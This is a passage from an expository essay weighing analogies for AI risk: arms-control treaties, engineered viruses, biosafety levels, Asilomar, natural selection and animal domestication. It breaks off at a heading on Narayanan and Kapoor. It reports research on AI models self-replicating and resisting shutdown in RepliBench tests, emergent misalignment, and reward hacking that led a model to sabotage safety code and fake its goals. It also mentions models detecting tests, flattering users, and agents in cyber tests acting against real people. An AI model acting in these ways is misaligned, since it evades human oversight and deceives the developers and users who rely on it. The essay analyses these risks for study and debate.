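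The researcher Mauricio Baker, who has studied successes and failures in verifying nuclear agreements, is more hopeful. In Hatz's summary, he argues that the problems may be manageable if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments prepare the methods in advance. Inspectors might establish how many chips a country has and how heavily it uses them. They would learn much less about what the models trained on them can do, so a treaty would probably have to limit the amount of computing.

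Even where there is something to measure, inspectors can miss it. In the 1980s the IAEA regularly inspected the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is an alternative to the IAEA as a model for AI, but a discouraging one. It covers equipment and knowledge that also have peaceful uses, it has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union violated it on an enormous scale.

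In 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should control uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and it rejected the plan. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and they draw the lesson that rivals won't regard an agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

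The lesson applies readily to AI, since a treaty that froze the number of chips each country owned would have much the same effect. But a single failure can't prove the lesson, and this one had other possible causes. Zaidi and Dafoe blame growing Cold War tensions, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics. Stalin also might have refused any plan that let foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union.

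Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the plan with the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the superpowers agreed to only once each could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from everyone else. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance would be and see a benefit in restraint. Even then, the agreement might not last. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026, although both countries knew how to count the warheads.

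## Engineered viruses as a comparison for AI

People who fear that an AI system could escape its developers' control often compare it with an engineered virus because a virus, unlike a bomb, can multiply. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the comparison to explain why AI developers might have little room for trial and error. When a bridge collapses, the damage is limited and engineers learn from it, whereas an engineered virus that escapes can spread and become harder to contain. Carlsmith thinks that a highly capable AI system seeking power its makers never meant it to have would be more like the virus, because it might copy itself and would become harder to stop as its power grew. Its makers would therefore need much higher safety standards than bridge builders do.

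This argument is about how careful developers should be if such a system might escape. It gives no reason to think that one will escape, and Carlsmith argues for that claim on other grounds.

### What makes an escaped virus hard to contain

Real escapes have had very different outcomes. In 1977 an influenza strain that had died out in the 1950s reappeared in China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world. It was almost identical to samples from about 1950, so virologists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. In 2004 researchers at an institute in Beijing caught SARS at work. Nine people fell ill and one died, but health officials traced the patients' contacts, quarantined them and ended the outbreak.

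The viruses that cause SARS and influenza both copy themselves inside cells and pass from person to person, and nobody can recall them once they are out. But people with SARS are most infectious when they are already very ill, so officials can isolate them in time, whereas people with influenza often pass it on before they know they have it.

Epidemiologists measure the spread of a disease by R, the average number of people each case infects. Roughly,

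R = contacts per day × chance of infection per contact × days infectious

R behaves like k in a chain reaction. If R is above 1, the outbreak grows, and if R is below 1, it dies out after an average of 1/(1 − R) cases, counting the first.

The same calculation works for an AI system that copies itself from computer to computer. Suppose, for illustration, that each copy tries to copy itself to ten computers a day, succeeds 2 per cent of the time, and runs for three days before someone shuts it down. R is then 10 × 0.02 × 3 = 0.6, and one escaped copy leads on average to 2.5 copies in all. If each copy runs for ten days instead, R is 2 and each generation is on average twice as large as the last. So a system that can copy itself is hard to contain only if its copies also run for long enough before someone stops them.

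### Can AI systems copy themselves?

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) says an AI agent self-replicates when it sets up a complete, working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. The copy has to include the model's weights (its trained parameters), its application code and the software environment it runs in. A coronavirus carries about 30,000 letters of genetic code and gets everything else it needs from its host. A large model's weights can take up hundreds of gigabytes, and most computers couldn't run the model, so it has far fewer possible hosts than a virus does, though smaller models can run on more machines.

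*RepliBench* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, broke self-replication into four abilities. An agent has to get hold of its own weights, obtain computers or the money to rent them, install itself on those computers, and keep people from shutting it down. The study tested these abilities separately in a closed environment, using simulated outside services where possible. The best model scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 kinds of task. The measure was generous, since one success in ten attempts counted as a pass, and a model that succeeds only once in fifteen attempts has about an even chance of passing. Allowing ten attempts is fair if failure has no consequences, but a failed break-in may alert somebody.

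The models were good at renting computers and handling cryptocurrency, but none could pass a simple identity check of the kind banks use. A few models failed tasks because they noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue, so a low score doesn't prove that a model lacks the skill.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations, while two models of summer 2025 succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. The best scores on the four abilities were 80 per cent for getting the weights, 84 for obtaining computers, 46 for installing a copy and 70 for keeping it running. If these were the chances of four independent steps in a single attempt, the whole attempt would succeed about 22 per cent of the time (0.80 × 0.84 × 0.46 × 0.70). This illustrative figure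 is probably too high for the real world, because the tasks were simplified and nobody was trying to catch the agent. The institute thought the models of 2025 were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. In May 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reported what may be the first experiment in which an AI model broke into another computer and set up a full copy of itself that could do the same.

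A virus copies itself whenever it reaches a suitable cell. An AI system that can replicate does so only if someone tells it to or if copying helps with a goal it is already pursuing. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute knew of no evidence that any model had tried to replicate without being told to. That is less reassuring now, because AI agents have since taken other harmful steps that nobody requested, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

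Open-weight and stolen models already cannot be recalled, just as a released virus cannot. But they spread more like a popular song than like influenza, because people copy them and do so because they want them.

Viruses also mutate, which is why last year's influenza vaccine may not work this year. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, found that small language models can replicate and evolve in principle, but that a model, unlike any organism, can reduce its own mutation rate to zero. If every copy is exact, a defence that stops one should stop the others. But if the model is a capable agent, the defence might still fail, because the model could change its tactics without changing its weights.

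A computer worm is a closer match for AI than any biological virus. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that spread across the early internet. He designed it to check whether a computer already had a copy, but to install another one time in seven anyway, in case the computer falsely reported having one. That rate was far too high, and copies piled up until the machines were too slow to use. By a common estimate, the worm reached about 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then connected. Programmers analyzed it and distributed fixes within days.

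Morris's worm supports Carlsmith's point that a small mistake can spread with the thing that contains it. It also supports some optimism, because the same repair worked on every computer of the same kind, and doctors can't repair bodies that way. But Carlsmith is worried about a system that could look for another way in after people had closed the first, which the worm couldn't do.

### Manheim and Byrnes

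David Manheim argued in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* (2024) that the differences between the two risks are more compelling than the similarities. He used "biorisk" to mean natural epidemics, laboratory accidents and biological weapons.

Manheim first compared what pathogens and AI can attack. Pathogens attack bodies, which change little, have evolved defences over a very long time, and have been studied extensively. AI could also harm people's bodies, but it could do harm through computer systems, infrastructure, the economy, courts and governments too, few of which can reliably withstand an attack. One reader objected that pathogens also attack crops and ecosystems, and Manheim replied that other hosts have similar defences. Another reader doubted that anyone understands immunology well, because an immunologist asked whether a new vaccine might make the immune system attack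 the body would say to run trials. Manheim answered that such trials at least exist, whereas nobody can verify that an AI system is safe without deploying it.

The second difference he gave was that people are better equipped to deal with engineered viruses than with dangerous AI. Health systems spend trillions of dollars a year and can turn much of that effort against a pandemic, laboratories have had decades to reduce accidents, and a treaty bans biological weapons. For AI, he counted at most a few thousand people working on the danger, with perhaps a few tens of millions of dollars a year, and no international law against building dangerous systems.

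The third was in standards. Doctors must report certain diseases, and they know whom to tell. Biologists mostly follow safety rules, partly because they would be the first to fall ill if they didn't. Manheim wrote that nobody in AI knew what to report or had anyone to report it to, and that many researchers opposed safeguards altogether. Some of this is out of date, since California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to report serious incidents.

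The last two differences depend on what people have set up so far, and they would shrink if governments did for AI what they have done for disease. Someone who compares AI to a virus may be urging governments to do this.

In the comments under Manheim's post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected to weighing similarities against differences at all. Like Hanson, he thought the question of whether two things are more alike or unalike has no answer without a purpose. His example was himself and Manheim, who are almost identical in a conversation about the hearts of different animals but probably not in one about films. In his view, a difference can invalidate a particular point someone makes with an analogy, but it can't count against the analogy in general.

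Manheim replied that people weren't being so careful. In his experience they either set out the relevant differences or drew a bad comparison. He was willing to say "often unhelpful" instead, and he gave examples of comparisons he would accept, such as that AI is like biological weapons in that countries will pursue it because it seems powerful, without appreciating the danger if it escapes their control. He strongly opposed the general claims that AI poses uncontrollable risks as pathogens do, or that governments should regulate it as they regulate pathogens.

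By then the two men disagreed about little except how to talk to people who haven't thought about the matter. Unlike the comparisons Manheim rejects, the ones he accepts come with a statement of what they are meant to show.

We need to know what conclusion the analogy is meant to support before we can tell whether a difference between AI and engineered viruses is an objection. Suppose, as in Manheim's first difference, that AI can do harm through many more channels than a pathogen can. That counts heavily against the conclusion that the methods we use against pandemics will also protect us from AI, but it supports the conclusion that an escaped AI system could be very hard to contain.

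### From biosafety levels to AI Safety Levels

In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy with AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms.

| Level | Typical organism and precautions | Anthropic's description of AI systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli*, on an open bench | No meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess |
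| 2 | Salmonella, with restricted access and cabinets for work that makes spray | Early signs of dangerous abilities, but little practical help beyond a search engine's |
| 3 | Tuberculosis bacteria, behind double doors with air flowing inwards | A substantially greater risk of catastrophic misuse, or some ability to act autonomously |
| 4 | Ebola virus, in sealed cabinets or suits with their own air supply | Not yet defined |

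A biosafety level is a set of precautions for working with an organism in a laboratory. To choose one, a laboratory considers how easily the organism spreads, how ill it makes people, whether a treatment exists, and what the staff will do with it. The same organism can therefore require different levels. For instance, technicians can test a patient's sample for the virus that causes COVID-19 at level 2, but they need level 3 to grow the virus.

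The part that carried over was the rule that greater danger requires stronger containment, which people agree on before the work starts. In 2024 Anthropic also revised its levels to name sets of safeguards, as the biological levels do. In May 2025 it applied level 3 to its model Claude Opus 4, mainly because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or similar weapon, though it hadn't established that the model would. A careful laboratory also uses stronger containment for an unfamiliar organism when it can't rule out a serious danger.

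Other parts of the biosafety scheme didn't carry over. Biologists know from patients how dangerous tuberculosis is before they bring it into a laboratory, but a developer has to build a model to find out what it can do. A level 4 laboratory tries to let nothing out, whereas Anthropic sells access to its models, so its level 3 safeguards have to protect the weights from thieves and also stop customers from getting dangerous answers.

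Preventing people from misusing a model has no close counterpart in a laboratory, because people deliberately look for ways round the safeguards. A high-efficiency air filter faces no such opposition, and it catches at least 99.97 per cent of particles of the size it is worst at stopping. The AI Security Institute found weaknesses in every system it tested. But when it compared two models released six months apart, its experts needed about 40 times as much effort to defeat the stronger one's safeguards against biological misuse. Developers can therefore make this kind of misuse much harder, but they can't quote a figure for their safeguards as they could for a filter.

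The biggest difference is who enforces the levels. An American laboratory that ignores the biosafety rules can lose its public funding, and for the most dangerous organisms the law requires registration and inspections. Anthropic wrote its own policy and can rewrite it, as it did in February 2026. According to Semafor, it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. One argument for the change is that a pause by one careful company might only let less careful ones get ahead. A laboratory that delays its work until safety equipment arrives has much less reason to worry about that. The biosafety comparison made Anthropic's scheme easy to understand, but it may also have made the pledge sound firmer than it was.

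### Asilomar

The biologists who called for a pause in 1974 also had no outside authority behind them at first. Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking other scientists to put off experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The following February, about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume the work.

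They agreed to match the containment to the estimated risk of each experiment, and to keep postponing the most dangerous ones. As a second barrier, they relied on bacteria too weakened to survive outside the laboratory. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules for the research it funded. The agency relaxed the rules over the next few years as the experiments proved safer than people had feared.

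Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, offers Asilomar as a precedent for AI, and says that its measures proved effective and that everyone observed the moratorium. The second claim is more useful, because the absence of outbreaks may show only that the experiments were never very dangerous, but getting rival scientists to stop was still an achievement. Eden also reports a 2015 study by Katja Grace, which found that the people at Asilomar, like those worried about AI, faced a new kind of risk that was hard to reason about. The main difference Grace found was that the biologists' risks seemed immediate, while human-level AI was at least fifteen years away, eleven of which have now passed.

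Whether AI researchers could do the same depends on why the biologists succeeded. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and most depended on a handful of public funders. They had almost nothing to sell yet, since Genentech, the first well-known company in the field, opened only in 1976. The organizers kept biological weapons and wider ethical questions off the agenda, and the weakened bacteria let everyone carry on working. AI developers, by contrast, have investors and customers waiting for the next model, and no established way to build one that works only in their own data centre.

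People have still tried to repeat Asilomar. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of new technology, brought AI researchers to the same conference centre, where they drew up 23 principles. In March 2023 the institute published an open letter asking every laboratory to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, including some eminent researchers, but no leading developer announced a pause.

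Narrower pauses have been easier to arrange. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a pause that began after agents in one of the institute's cyber tests acted against real people. The institute suspended its riskiest cyber tests, tightened the agents' internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them. By October 1 it was ready to resume most of its evaluations. Like the biologists who met at Asilomar, the institute's researchers stopped, improved containment and went back to work. But the biologists had stopped in 1974 before anything went wrong, and had persuaded their competitors to stop as well.

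## Natural selection and other animals as comparisons for AI

Natural selection is the only process we know of that has produced minds as capable as ours, so people often use it to try to predict what training will do to an AI system. Selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves. Biologists measure an individual's success at passing on its genes by its inclusive genetic fitness, which counts its own offspring and, with less weight, the extra offspring it helps its relatives raise. A niece counts half as much as a daughter because she shares half as many of one's genes.

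Hardly anyone tries to maximize this quantity. People eat because they are hungry and have sex because they enjoy it, and they invented contraception to have the sex without the children. The argument from evolution goes roughly like this:

1. Natural selection favoured behaviour that spread genes.
2. It produced humans, who want things that used to go along with spreading genes, such as sex and sweet food.
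3. Humans kept pursuing those things after technology had separated them from the spread of genes.
4. Training favours behaviour that scores well on the developers' measure, much as selection favoured behaviour that spread genes.
5. So a trained AI system may come to want things that merely went along with a high score, and may pursue them even where they conflict with what its developers intended.

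Step 4 refers to gradient descent, which developers use to train nearly all current AI models. A program calculates how a slight change to each of the model's parameters would affect the score, then adjusts them all in the direction that improves the score. Like natural selection, gradient descent depends on what the system does, not why it does it.

### Soares and the sharp left turn

Nate Soares gave the best-known version of this comparison in *A central AI alignment problem*, a 2022 essay. He expects that some AI system will eventually be able to master fields far from its training, such as bioengineering, and that the good behaviour its developers trained into it will fail to carry over at the same time. He calls this moment a "sharp left turn". In his central analogy, our ape ancestors couldn't have eaten for the sake of their genes, because they couldn't reason about genes. Humans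 can reason about genes, but they still eat because they like food.

Soares also gives a reason that doesn't depend on apes. Accurate thinking helps with almost any task, so many kinds of training push a system towards it, while nothing pushes nearly as hard towards the goals its developers intend. He imagines a company that trains a system to let certain characters in video games switch it off. The training seems to work. But once the system can reason well about the wider world, it can work out that being switched off would prevent it from achieving whatever goals it has, and it stops letting the characters do so.

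He concedes that his view is hard to test. He doesn't count a language model's good answers to moral questions as evidence against it, because he expects such answers before the turn. He says that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, but that people who doubt him now may keep doubting until it is too late.

### The 2025 book

Soares and Yudkowsky repeatedly use evolution as a comparison in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they argue that if anyone builds superhuman AI, the default outcome is losing control of it. One of their examples is the human taste for sugar, which once led people to energy-rich food and now leads them to sucralose, which is sweet but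 supplies no energy.

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, explains why selection produced such tastes. A squirrel could in principle hide nuts as part of a plan to survive the winter and breed in the spring. But its ancestors had to survive winters before any of them had a brain that could make such a plan. An urge to hide nuts was a much simpler solution. The supplement predicts that gradient descent, too, will settle on whatever most easily improves the score.

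Their example from AI is flattery. People often rated language models highly in training for flattering them, and some models seem to have acquired something like an urge to flatter, which persists even when a user is losing touch with reality. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the training data didn't distinguish between helping people and getting them to say they were helped. This example supports their case better than the squirrel does, because it shows the proposed cause operating in AI.

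An obvious objection is that many people do want children. In *A lot of people want kids*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people compete for places at elite universities far more than for the chance to donate to sperm banks, which have to pay their donors. They also imagine a treatment that prevents disease by replacing all the DNA in a child's cells with something else. They expect parents would welcome it once it had proved safe, which would show that parents love their children and not their genes. This is only a guess about what parents would do, whereas the sperm bank example is evidence of how people behave.

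*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* acknowledges large differences between selection and training. Selection acts on the genome, which in humans has about 3 billion letters, would fit in 750 megabytes, and has to specify a whole brain. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter of a model directly. The parameters of Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta, take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than a thousand times as much as the genome.

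Yudkowsky and Soares think this difference in capacity makes AI more dangerous. They argue that a small genome can't hold a complete guide to when lying is safe, so selection sometimes made people really care about honesty, because that was a simpler way to make them look honest. A large model has room for the guide. They may be right, but their argument depends on how gradient descent works, and the evolution of humans from apes no longer supports it. They also advise care with biological analogies in general.

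### Pope's two training runs

The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks it is a mistake to compare natural selection to AI training. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he argues that training corresponds instead to the learning a person does over a lifetime. Selection changes genes, and genes set up a baby's brain, including the circuits that make sugar pleasant. The brain then learns from its pleasures, its pains and its wrong predictions.

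Pope sees a hunter-gatherer of 50,000 years ago and a modern person as two systems of the same design with different training. The hunter-gatherer learned in a world without ice cream or condoms, and the modern person learns in a world with both. The argument from evolution instead treats them as a single system that was trained in the first world and then released into the second. If a company trained one model on medieval manuscripts and another on the modern web, and the two behaved differently, we couldn't infer from that whether either model would change its behaviour after release.

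Pope concludes that learning within a lifetime is a closer match for AI training than evolution is. He claims only that this comparison is much more informative than the one with evolution, not that it is very informative.

His objection counts against the claim that human history shows a trained system going wrong in new surroundings, but not against another version of the argument. Our ancestors evolved rewards that stood in for fitness, such as the pleasure of sweetness, and these later stopped tracking fitness. Developers also use stand-ins, such as a user's click on a thumbs-up button, and these can fail in the same way. Unlike natural selection, though, developers can notice the failure and change the reward.

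Part of the disagreement is about how much of human psychology is learned within a lifetime. Steven Byrnes, answering the question CuriousApe11 asked in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), agreed that evolution mostly designed a way of learning. He pointed out that other thinkers, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, give learning within a lifetime a smaller role, and he thought Yudkowsky and Soares were closer to them. If genes determine most of what we want, selection did much of the training, and Pope's distinction matters less.

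### Why humans pulled ahead

Soares also uses evolution to argue that AI abilities may rise suddenly. He notes that humans quickly surpassed every other animal at flying high and carrying heavy loads, though natural selection had never favoured either ability in humans.

Pope answers with a rough calculation. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.26 billion adjustments over a 20-year generation, while selection adjusts the genes once. He says that in most animals, what an individual learns dies with it, but humans teach some of it to their children. If even one part in 10,000 survives, culture gains more than 100,000 adjustments for each one that selection makes, and Pope thinks the brain's adjustments are probably better ones too. On this account, humans pulled ahead because brains had always learned much faster than selection changed genes, and culture then let humans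 pass on some of what they learned.

AI developers have no comparable source of sudden gains, because they already spend most of their computing on training the model itself. To repeat what evolution did, Pope says, they would have to build a learner inside the system whose goals didn't refer to what the developers wanted, give it about a billion times as much optimization as the process outside it, and leave it unsupervised. He compares this to a car company that uses landmines as hubcaps, and argues that other car makers have nothing to learn from the explosions. He accepts that progress could still speed up sharply if AI systems did AI research or gathered their own training data, but thinks people can study both in today's systems.

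Quintin Pope concludes that once we understand why humans pulled ahead of other animals, and see that the reason doesn't apply to AI, we shouldn't cite evolution at all when forecasting the pace of AI. A reply, *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects that this standard would also rule out most other arguments from past cases. It may, but when we know what caused a past outcome and know that the cause is absent for AI, the past case seems to add nothing to the forecast.

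Pope's explanation of the human case is easier to doubt. Young chimpanzees learn from their elders how to crack nuts with stones, so other species also pass on some of what they learn. One reader pointed out that farming societies later pulled far ahead of other human groups, even though all of them already had culture, and Pope's account doesn't explain that second jump. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* traces part of the dispute to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI systems' learning. It gives reasons for reassurance as well as concern, but ends up mostly pessimistic.

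### Possible or likely

Human evolution shows that a process which favours one thing can produce a capable mind that pursues another, but not how often this happens. Squirrels and peacocks don't count as further examples, because natural selection produced them too. Nobody was trying to make our ancestors care about their genes, so human evolution shows at most what happens when nobody tries.

People disagree about whether natural selection failed. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that selection succeeded enormously by its own measure, since there are more than eight billion humans and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* suggests that, if the analogy holds, AI systems should be much more likely to do what they were selected for. Selection favoured particular traits, such as enjoying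 sex, and people still enjoy sex. Yudkowsky and Soares can point to falling birth rates as evidence that selection failed. The same history therefore supports opposite forecasts for AI, depending on what we say selection was for.

Several reviewers of the book made related complaints. Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* called the book's case more an extended metaphor than an argument and found no theory in it that data could test. Barnett co-founded Mechanize, which wants to automate work with AI. Clara Collier wrote in *More Was Possible*, her review for the magazine Asterisk, that the book was full of examples that didn't quite make sense. Jakub Kraus wrote in Lawfare in December 2025 that the book's thesis remained unproven, partly because nobody knows how hard it is to give an AI system the intended goals.

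Robin Hanson read the book as claiming that knowing how a mind was trained tells you little about what it will want later. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, he doubted that we could predict nothing at all. A reader of Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, replied that the book claims only that we can't predict the details. Someone who knew what humans needed to eat might have guessed that they would love raw bear fat with honey and salt flakes, and would have missed ice cream. (Someone has since served the bear fat to volunteers, and it turns out that a person can like it better than ice cream.)

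*Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that people like ice cream but not jet fuel. Our tastes missed the target, but not by much. The risk from AI therefore depends on how far an AI system's motives miss their target, and on whether a miss of that size would lead the system to harm people. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith argues that an AI system with rather alien motives could still be safe if it followed instructions in the situations that matter.

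### Experiments on trained models

Researchers can now test whether training can have unintended effects on AI by training a model and examining it, so they no longer have to rely on comparisons with apes.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model about other subjects, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight questions they had selected, it gave harmful or anti-human answers about 20 per cent of the time. On a larger set of questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers to the eight questions.

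They also tested an explanation by training another copy on the same kind of flawed code, but with requests in which the user asked for flawed code for a computer security class. That copy showed almost none of the effect. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect, which seems to have depended on the assistant deceiving someone.

MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, used a setup closer to ordinary training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a program exit early so that the tests appear to pass. They then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing ones where they knew cheating would work. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in ways that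 nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. In about half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, its private reasoning showed that it was pretending to have better goals than it did.

When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it kept cheating, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. A plausible explanation is that the model no longer learned to see itself as a system that breaks rules.

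Both experiments support the general claim that training can produce behaviour its designers didn't ask for. They also provide causes, comparisons and rates, which the history of condoms can't. But the researchers set up the training to go wrong, so the rates don't show how often ordinary training goes wrong. The models' bad behaviour also looks less like a squirrel following an instinct than like someone playing a villain, a role the models could have learned from human writing.

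Changing Lanes' *Book Review* criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for never establishing that a capable AI system must come to want things. When the review was reposted, its author added some counterevidence from an Anthropic report in which models graded transcripts. The models gave good grades about 74 per cent of the time when told that a bad grade would lead to punishment for the transcript's author, and 3 per cent of the time when told that a good grade would. Apparently nobody had asked the models to be merciful, so if mercy explains the result, it is an unintended motive, though one familiar to humans.

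### Gorillas and ants

A second argument from animals concerns power. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls it the gorilla problem. Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people decide, because people are more intelligent. If we build machines more intelligent than ourselves, our survival may come to depend on what the machines decide.

Others use ants. When people build a skyscraper on an ant heap, Yudkowsky told the journalist Ezra Klein, they aren't trying to kill the ants. Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, sets out the premises more fully:

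1. The more intelligent a creature is, the more effectively it can change its surroundings to suit its goals.
2. Humans are far more intelligent than ants, and want to build suburbs where ants want to have colonies.
3. So humans destroy the colonies, without hating the ants.
4. A superintelligent AI system would be to us as we are to ants, and its goals might differ from ours.
5. So it might destroy us, without hating us.

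The argument is a good answer to people who think a machine would need to be angry or evil to be dangerous, but it assumes that someone will build such a machine. The computer scientist Cal Newport objected to this assumption in late 2025. His essay *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* compares Yudkowsky to a speaker who lectures a conference about fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus without explaining how anyone could clone one. An AI safety researcher replied in the comments that if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning the animal, and many expected to succeed within 20 years, it would be time to discuss fences. Newport also thought the best coding models could do little beyond simple demonstrations, but they have improved a great deal since then.

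If someone does build it, the gorilla comparison supports the conclusion that our fate would depend on what the machine wanted, but not that our fate would be bad. In the Virunga Mountains of central Africa, the number of mountain gorillas rose from about 250 in 1981 to about 600 in 2016 because people protected them. Over roughly the same period, the Grauer's gorillas of eastern Congo lost more than half their number to hunting, war and mining. The two kinds of gorilla are about equally intelligent, and their fates differed because people treated them differently. Transformer's *Book Review* makes a similar point about monkeys, which people keep around even though eliminating them might suit us better.

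Ants have done well too. By a 2022 estimate, there are about 20 quadrillion of them, or some 2.5 million for each person. Builders destroy the colonies on their sites and ignore the rest. The comparison supports a prediction of human extinction only if we also assume that an AI system's goals would require nearly all the land or energy on Earth. Some goals may require that, but the comparison gives us no reason to expect it.

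Torres warns in the same article against attributing human traits to AI. But the comparison puts the AI in the place of the human builders, whose appetite for land has an evolutionary history. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper, explains that aliens that evolved by natural selection might plausibly share our selfishness and hunger for power because selection is ruthlessly competitive. Optimists about AI answer that the analogy fails here, since a machine need not have such a history. However, a milder form of the same pressure might apply to AI if companies keep whichever systems compete best.

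The most important difference is that gorillas didn't make us. They never trained early humans, tested them or chose which ones to keep, and we didn't learn to think by reading what gorillas had written. AI developers do train, test and select their systems, which learn from human writing. Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the point about human writing that a system can learn to predict what drunk people say without getting drunk, so it could also learn to imitate friendliness without being friendly. Training on human text therefore doesn't guarantee human values, but it may still affect a model's values, and the experiments with flawed code suggest that what a model picks up from people can include their vices.

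### A chimpanzee or a golden retriever

In a 2023 podcast interview, Ajeya Cotra repeated an analogy she had heard, that training an AI system is like raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. It may be charming, but however well you raise it, "it could just tear off your face when it's an adult". Barnett asked why she had chosen a chimpanzee when a golden retriever would have worked equally well.

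A chimpanzee and a golden retriever are both animals that people can raise from infancy, and both have minds unlike ours. An argument about AI that relies only on these similarities could use either animal, and the choice would determine its conclusion. The chimpanzee example shows that a gentle upbringing doesn't guarantee a gentle adult, but neither example can show whether AI will probably turn out well or badly.

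Counting cases doesn't solve the problem unless we first decide what to count. The geographer Jared Diamond listed 148 species of large plant-eating mammals that people might have domesticated, and found that people had succeeded with 14, or about 9 per cent. Counting individual animals that live with people instead gives hundreds of millions of dogs and thousands of captive chimpanzees. Success therefore looks rare if we count species but normal if we count individuals. Neither count fits the question well, since Diamond's species failed for many reasons, including slow growth and a refusal to breed in captivity.

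To choose comparison animals fairly, we would first ask what makes some hand-reared animals safe. We would then list animals with and without that cause, before checking how many of them attacked their owners. The Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev did something better by running an experiment. In 1959 he began breeding silver foxes in Siberia, choosing the ones least hostile to people as parents. His team limited the foxes' contact with humans so that upbringing couldn't explain the results. The share of pups eager for human company reached 18 per cent by the tenth generation and 35 per cent by the twentieth.

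Breeding can make an animal tame, and it accounts for much of the difference between the retriever and the chimpanzee. AI developers also select for behaviour, so the retriever is the better comparison in this respect. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that breeding is a better analogy for training than natural selection is, because developers can deliberately shape what they get. He thought that if people bred humans for friendliness and obedience, those humans would probably stay friendly up to the limits of present human ability. He expected the method to fail eventually, but plausibly only far beyond that level.

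A member of MIRI's staff, speaking personally, replied with the example of tigers. A tiger is bright orange because its prey can't tell orange from green, so its coat hides it from deer but not from people. Developers can likewise select only for what they test, and a model may be odd in ways that no test reveals. Selection can also produce traits that nobody selected for. Breeders wanted pugs with flat faces and also got pugs that struggle to breathe. Belyaev's foxes developed floppy ears and patchy coats, though some of these traits may have been in the stock from the start.

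A critic of this reply pointed out that developers can specify a model's behaviour in billions of examples, far more precisely than any breeder can, since no one could breed a dog to speak perfect English. The critic added that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns rather than strange ones. But some AI models can already detect when they are being tested, whereas a fox doesn't know which response will get it chosen as a parent. A model that behaved well only when it detected a test would pass the same selection as one that always behaved well.

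## Electricity, cars and the record of past technologies

People who expect AI to turn out tolerably well often compare it with electricity or the car. Both frightened people at first. When the White House got electric light in 1891, President Benjamin Harrison and his wife reportedly left the switches to the staff for fear of a shock. Both technologies spread over decades and killed people, but became far safer as engineers and governments gained experience. On this view, AI is the same kind of technology, so it too will spread slowly, do some harm and become safer with use.

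This argument has an advantage over comparing AI to a single technology, such as the hammer or the bomb, because it draws on a long record of past technologies. Its weak point is the claim that AI belongs with them.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's version

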